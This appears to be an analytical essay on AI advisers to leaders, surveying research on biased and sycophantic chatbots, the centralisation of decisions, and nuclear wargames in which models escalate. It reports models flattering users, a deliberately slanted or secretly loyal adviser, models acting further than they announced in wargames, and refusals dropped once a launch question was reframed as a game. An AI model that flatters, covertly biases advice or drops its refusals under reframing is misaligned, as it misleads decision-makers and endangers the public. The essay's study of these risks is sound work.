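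An adviser can also push people in a chosen direction. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher and colleagues, 2025), about 300 American Democrats and Republicans played the mayor of a city and divided money between public services. They could discuss their choices with a chatbot that was either neutral or deliberately slanted to the left or right. People's budgets moved in the direction of the slant, even when the slant went against their own party. This makes the hijacked or secretly loyal adviser of the Forethought scenarios more plausible, because an adviser can shift a budget without telling a spectacular lie. The effect on real mayors would probably be smaller, because they have staff, lobbyists and voters who argue back.

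Flattery reinforces people's existing opinions. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. Personal conflicts are very different from government decisions, but a leader who picks an AI adviser by how good its answers seem may pick the worst one because it flatters them.

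A flattering adviser can leave a leader worse informed than no adviser at all. Suppose half of a prime minister's plans are good, and she carries out only the plans her adviser approves. Out of 100 plans, an honest adviser that judges each one correctly 80% of the time would approve 40 good plans and 10 bad ones, so an approved plan has an 80% chance of being good. A flatterer would approve all 100, including the 50 bad ones. If she mistakes the flatterer for the honest adviser, she will carry out those 50 bad plans believing that each has an 80% chance of being good. With no adviser, she would have known that the chance was 50%.

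### Whether decisions move to the centre

AI advice may also change who makes decisions inside an organisation. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among people on the spot, who can't easily pass it on. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI could weaken this obstacle by turning local knowledge into data that others can use and by letting people at the centre process far more information. Both changes would favour concentrating decisions, and perhaps ownership.

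In the election example, a volunteer hears that tenants on her estate have begun a rent strike. Headquarters used to learn of such things a week later, if at all, so it let the local branch decide what to do. If every volunteer's notes go straight into a model, headquarters can know by the evening and direct all ten campaigns itself. But the branch can use a model too. If it depended on headquarters for polling analysis and legal advice, it can now get much of both on its own and has less reason to obey. Which effect is larger depends on whether AI does more to move local facts to the centre or expert skill to the branches. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a theoretical case for the first, but showing how common it is will require studies of real organisations.

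Maven can be read as evidence that AI centralizes military control or that it spreads control more widely. It puts information from at least 179 sources on one screen, so a senior commander can see and direct from one place what once required eight or nine systems. But it also has tens of thousands of users throughout the military, many of them fairly junior. The reduction in staff is clearer evidence of concentration, because when 20 people can do work that took 2,000, far fewer people know about a decision before it happens.

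Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said that if he ran the council today he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" use AI instead of hiring 20 economists, according to Mint's *AI advising the White House?*. After criticism, he said he would keep a skeleton staff. The article's writer, who once worked for the council, replies that its most important job is to stop bad ideas. Kenneth Arrow, who later won a Nobel prize, used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was writing a memo at the council in the 1960s opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with an atomic bomb.

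The claim that models tend not to call out bad ideas is too sweeping, since a model will usually list the drawbacks of atomic excavation if asked. A better argument is that human advisers can object more freely than a model can. The council's leaders are political appointees, but many of its economists are on leave from universities and will return to them, so they lose little by saying no. They can also raise a problem nobody asked about, or resign in public. A model answers the person who consults it, and that person can end the conversation.

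Records could restore some of this check. Raskin and Garcia argue that the president's conversations with chatbots belong to the public under a 1978 law on presidential records, and they asked for a private briefing by 11 November 2026. The National Archives already tells federal agencies to keep a record of AI output they rely on for a decision. A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves everything the law requires. If it does, historians will eventually see which answers came before a decision and which came after it, but much too late to stop a bad plan.

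## Whether advising every side makes conflict more or less likely

Good advice can help a faction plan a plot as well as help an opposition party notice one. Suppose three groups in a country are capable of attempting a coup, and each has a 2% chance of trying in any year. There will be at least one attempt in about 6% of years. If cheap advice makes thirty groups capable and each is half as likely to try, the figure rises to about 26%. The government also has an adviser and may defeat nearly all of these attempts, so the country could become much more violent with little change in who holds power.

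### How good advice could start a fight

Slow planning sometimes stops an accident from turning into a war. If a ministry needs three weeks to plan a response to a border incident, the other side has that long to explain that a lost patrol crossed by mistake. If a model drafts the response in an hour, ministers may act on the first report, especially if they think the other side's model has already finished. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that keeps nuclear rivals from attacking each other.

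Each side may also fear the other's next model. Suppose two equally strong states both want a province worth 100 units, and each would lose the equivalent of 15 units by fighting a war, whether or not it won. With an even chance of winning, each can expect 50 − 15 = 35 units from fighting. Now suppose one state will get a much better AI military adviser next year, which will cut its rival's chance of winning to 20%. The rival can expect 35 units from a war today but only 5 from a war next year. It would accept a deal that reliably gave it 40, but the other state could break any deal once it had the new model. An honest adviser might have to tell the rival to fight now, and a more accurate forecast would only make the coming decline clearer. A rule like Cotra's, which would let both states buy the model as soon as its developer began to use it, would remove the motive to attack early in this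 case.

All of this could happen with excellent advisers. If models also lean towards aggressive options, giving one to every side would be worse still.

### How better forecasts could prevent one

Wars can also start because both sides expect to win. If each state in the example thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 55 units from fighting, and no division of 100 can give them both that much. If good advisers persuade both that the chance is 50%, each expects 35, and any split that gives each more than 35 is better for both than war. Advisers could also look for other treaties, such as one that gives the port to one state and the water rights to the other.

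The resulting peace may be very unequal. If the stronger state really has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 75 units from a war and won't settle for less, so the weaker state keeps at most 25. The weaker state still does better than it would by fighting, since on average it would lose more than it gained. Accurate advice could therefore prevent wars and leave power just as concentrated. For the advice to have this effect, both sides have to trust the forecast, and a side with hidden strength has a reason to dispute it.

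Few experiments have tested whether people with AI advisers reach better settlements with each other. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Players valued the colours differently and didn't know each other's values, so they could easily miss trades that would have benefited both sides. Everyone played three games with help from the same model. In one it was an adviser that suggested moves, in another a coach that commented on the player's own idea, and in another a delegate that could move for the player.

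In an earlier study, groups without AI had captured 54% of the possible gains. Access to the adviser made almost no difference (p = 0.89). Access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points, but this might be luck, since the p-value was 0.10 after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help. The adviser's suggestions seem to have been good, because accepted trades that started from one created about 20% more joint gain than trades players proposed on their own. But players often changed or ignored the suggestions in favour of cautious, even swaps.

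The experiment is weak evidence against the view that AI advisers make peace more likely. Players had only 60 seconds per turn, and the model took about 11 of those seconds to answer, while a cabinet can usually spend longer on a treaty. Players also had no way to start a war, so the experiment tested whether advice helps people find gains from trade, but not whether it stops them from fighting.

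### Nuclear crises played by AI models

Payne studied fighting by having the models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more warheads and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

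On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, with protests, sanctions, conventional war and smaller nuclear strikes in between. The simulation revealed both actions at once and gave territory to the side that had escalated further. A side that got far enough ahead won immediately. Nuclear moves carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which escalated the action by up to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

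In 95% of the games, at least one side escalated to a tactical nuclear strike, meaning one against a military target. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening the other's major cities. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or withdrawal, even when it was losing badly. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents backed down on the next turn only 27% of the time.

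| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached tactical strikes or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, deliberately |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. Claude usually did what it announced while the stakes were low, but went further than announced once nuclear weapons were involved. Gemini was hard to predict throughout.

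GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. Its most escalatory action in a typical game without one was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward, but with a deadline it typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. In another game, it justified a nuclear strike on the last turn by writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

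The deadlines may not be the only cause, because the games with deadlines also used different stories. In one, an enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another, an enemy planned to overthrow the government. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising and declining powers. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them.

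### From playing a leader to advising one

The rules gave the models good reasons to escalate. Using nuclear weapons against an opponent that used only conventional ones gained territory, while a concession could only lose it. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so a leader who destroyed the enemy's cities a turn earlier could win. The models couldn't see the numerical value of each action, but they could see how the balance of territory changed. Every gain for one side was a loss for the other, so the game can't test whether better forecasts help rivals find a compromise. Claude predicted its opponents most accurately and used that skill to beat them.

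The briefings also encouraged the models to act early. In the first-strike story, the models read that whoever struck first would probably "survive and dominate". Payne also reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. But the briefing had told the rising power that this was its moment, which makes the result weaker evidence for the fear of a rival's next model.

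Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide data about language models rather than about the people who would fight a nuclear war. This matters less here, since anyone considering an AI adviser needs data about models. But they need data about what models recommend to a leader, and Payne's models played the leader themselves. Panda and Reddie also suggest why models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. If this explanation is right, an AI adviser would repeat the public exaggerations to officials who know not to believe them.

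The earlier wargames have the same limitation. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let five models make decisions for invented countries. Stanford HAI's brief on the study, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear weapons. The study itself, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), warns that people might rely on a model's advice so heavily that the model would effectively be making the decisions. To the extent that automation bias has this effect, advising a leader becomes more like playing one.

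*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how 214 national security experts and teams of players simulated by models handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed but differed significantly in individual actions. Payne says the study showed that models were much more aggressive, which is a stronger claim than its abstract makes. A more important finding for strategic advice is that the simulated teams behaved much the same whether the model was told to play pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. An adviser with that weakness couldn't tell a leader how a particular rival would react. Newer models may have overcome it, since Payne's models described their opponents' habits quite accurately.

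Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing advice in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a real country in 151 scenarios written by experts, and asked each model every question five times. In crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and recommended actually using them in less than 2%.

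That lower figure isn't directly comparable to the 95% in Payne's games, because he counts a whole game if a single action in it reached the tactical level. His counts imply that between 4% and 11% of individual choices reached that level, including some threats against cities, which his scale ranks above a tactical strike. Even an adviser that recommends nuclear use in 2% of its answers has a 45% chance of doing so at least once in a crisis that involves 30 separate questions. A leader can reject that advice but may have to do so several times.

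The models' answers also depended on whom they were advising. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers to North Korea and 10% of answers to the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that the difference may be sensible, because some states rely on early nuclear threats to deter a stronger army. But it means one model could advise every side and still recommend much more threatening actions to some than to others.

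Some evidence supports the hopeful view too. Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options on a sample of questions, and the models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which is how a negotiator might begin. So models that can only choose from a list may look less cooperative than they are. The study has no human answers for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether these advisers are more or less dangerous than the generals and officials they might replace.

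The language and framing of a request can also change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models the same nine-round history of a dispute over an invented resource, varying only the language, and asked for the next move. Some of them chose a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, according to Jensen and colleagues. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A leader who asked for such advice might therefore get a refusal at first, then an answer once her staff rephrased the question.

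### When rivals ask the same model

If a model always gave the same plan to anyone in the same situation, the governing party could learn the small party's plan by describing that party's position to the model. With current models, this would work only some of the time. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs of a model agreed on just 43% of the crisis questions. Judging by the study's figures, two separate runs would give the same answer about two-thirds of the time, even with only five options. Two detailed campaign plans would match less often. Advice is even harder to predict when the parties use different models, because 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on these questions.

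Copies of the same model share mistakes, as in the Kickstarter tournament. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. But agreement isn't always a sign of shared error, since two advisers may both say that a besieged city will fall because it obviously will. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that models' apparent excess agreement can almost disappear, depending on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models.

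Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared adviser can do harm even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two competing firms choose between applicants using either their own judgement or a better algorithm available to both. Each firm may be right to choose the algorithm, yet society can end up worse off than before the algorithm existed. This can happen because the second firm to choose relies on a ranking with the same mistakes, instead of assessing the remaining applicants independently.

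Something similar could happen to two small parties that both want to unseat ministers. If each relied on its own organisers, they might pick different districts. If the same model sends both to the district with the weakest minister, they may split the opposition vote and let him keep his seat. Each party can guard against this by asking what to do if the other gets the same advice. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do much better if they use a shared algorithm's output strategically instead of just following it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that shared advice doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studies. But the worst result in a hiring market is a poor match between firms and workers, so this conclusion gives little reason to think that shared advice is safe for armies.

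### Two sides told to strike first

Suppose two hostile states each have missiles that the other could destroy in a surprise attack. The table shows the result for one state, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −50 |
| **Strike** | −10 | −30 |

Neither side wants a war, since waiting is best if the rival waits. But if the rival will strike with probability *p*, a side loses 50*p* on average by waiting and 10 + 20*p* by striking, so striking is better once *p* is above one-third.

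Suppose two rival states ask the same AI model whether to strike first. The real chance of an attack is 20%, so both should wait, but the model puts it at 40%. At that estimate, each state would lose 20 on average by waiting and 18 by striking, so the model recommends striking first. Both states strike, and each loses 30. The recommendation also seems to confirm itself, because a president who knows that her rival uses the same model, and expects him to follow it, should now put the chance of an attack near 100%, which makes striking look even better.

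The same reasoning favours peace if the model recommends waiting and both leaders know it. An adviser that accounts for both sides getting its answer should therefore recommend waiting, as long as it can expect both to comply.

Shared errors can make war less likely here. Suppose any adviser has a 10% chance of wrongly recommending a strike. With two unrelated advisers, there is a 19% chance that at least one state attacks. With a single adviser that tells both states the same thing, the chance is only 10%. Independent advisers were better in the earlier example of ten groups watching the government because only one of them had to be right, but in a missile crisis one wrong adviser is enough to start a war. However, a shared adviser's mistakes could affect many crises at once. If ten pairs of rivals faced similar crises and all relied on one model, they might all go to war in the same week.

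An adviser loses this advantage if its answer changes from run to run. Jensen and colleagues found that for 24% of crisis questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A president who is told to wait can't be sure that her rival was told the same. She could describe his position to the model and run it 100 times. If it recommends striking in 40 of those runs, and he follows whatever advice he gets, the chance that he will attack is above one-third, so she should ignore her own advice and strike first. He can do the same calculation about her.

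The three games in which Payne's models played themselves show how much may depend on which model both sides use. The two copies of Claude escalated quickly, and one won on the seventh turn. The two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and did no more than warn that they might consider nuclear weapons. Gemini's game lasted nine turns. But each pair played a different scenario, and the GPT-5.2 game had no deadline, so a second game could easily have turned out differently.

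Leaders can make a first strike less tempting without improving the advice. If the states in the example hid or moved their missiles so that a surprise attack cost the victim 35 instead of 50, striking first would be worthwhile only when *p* was above two-thirds. Even if the model still estimated the danger at 40% instead of 20%, it would advise both sides to wait.
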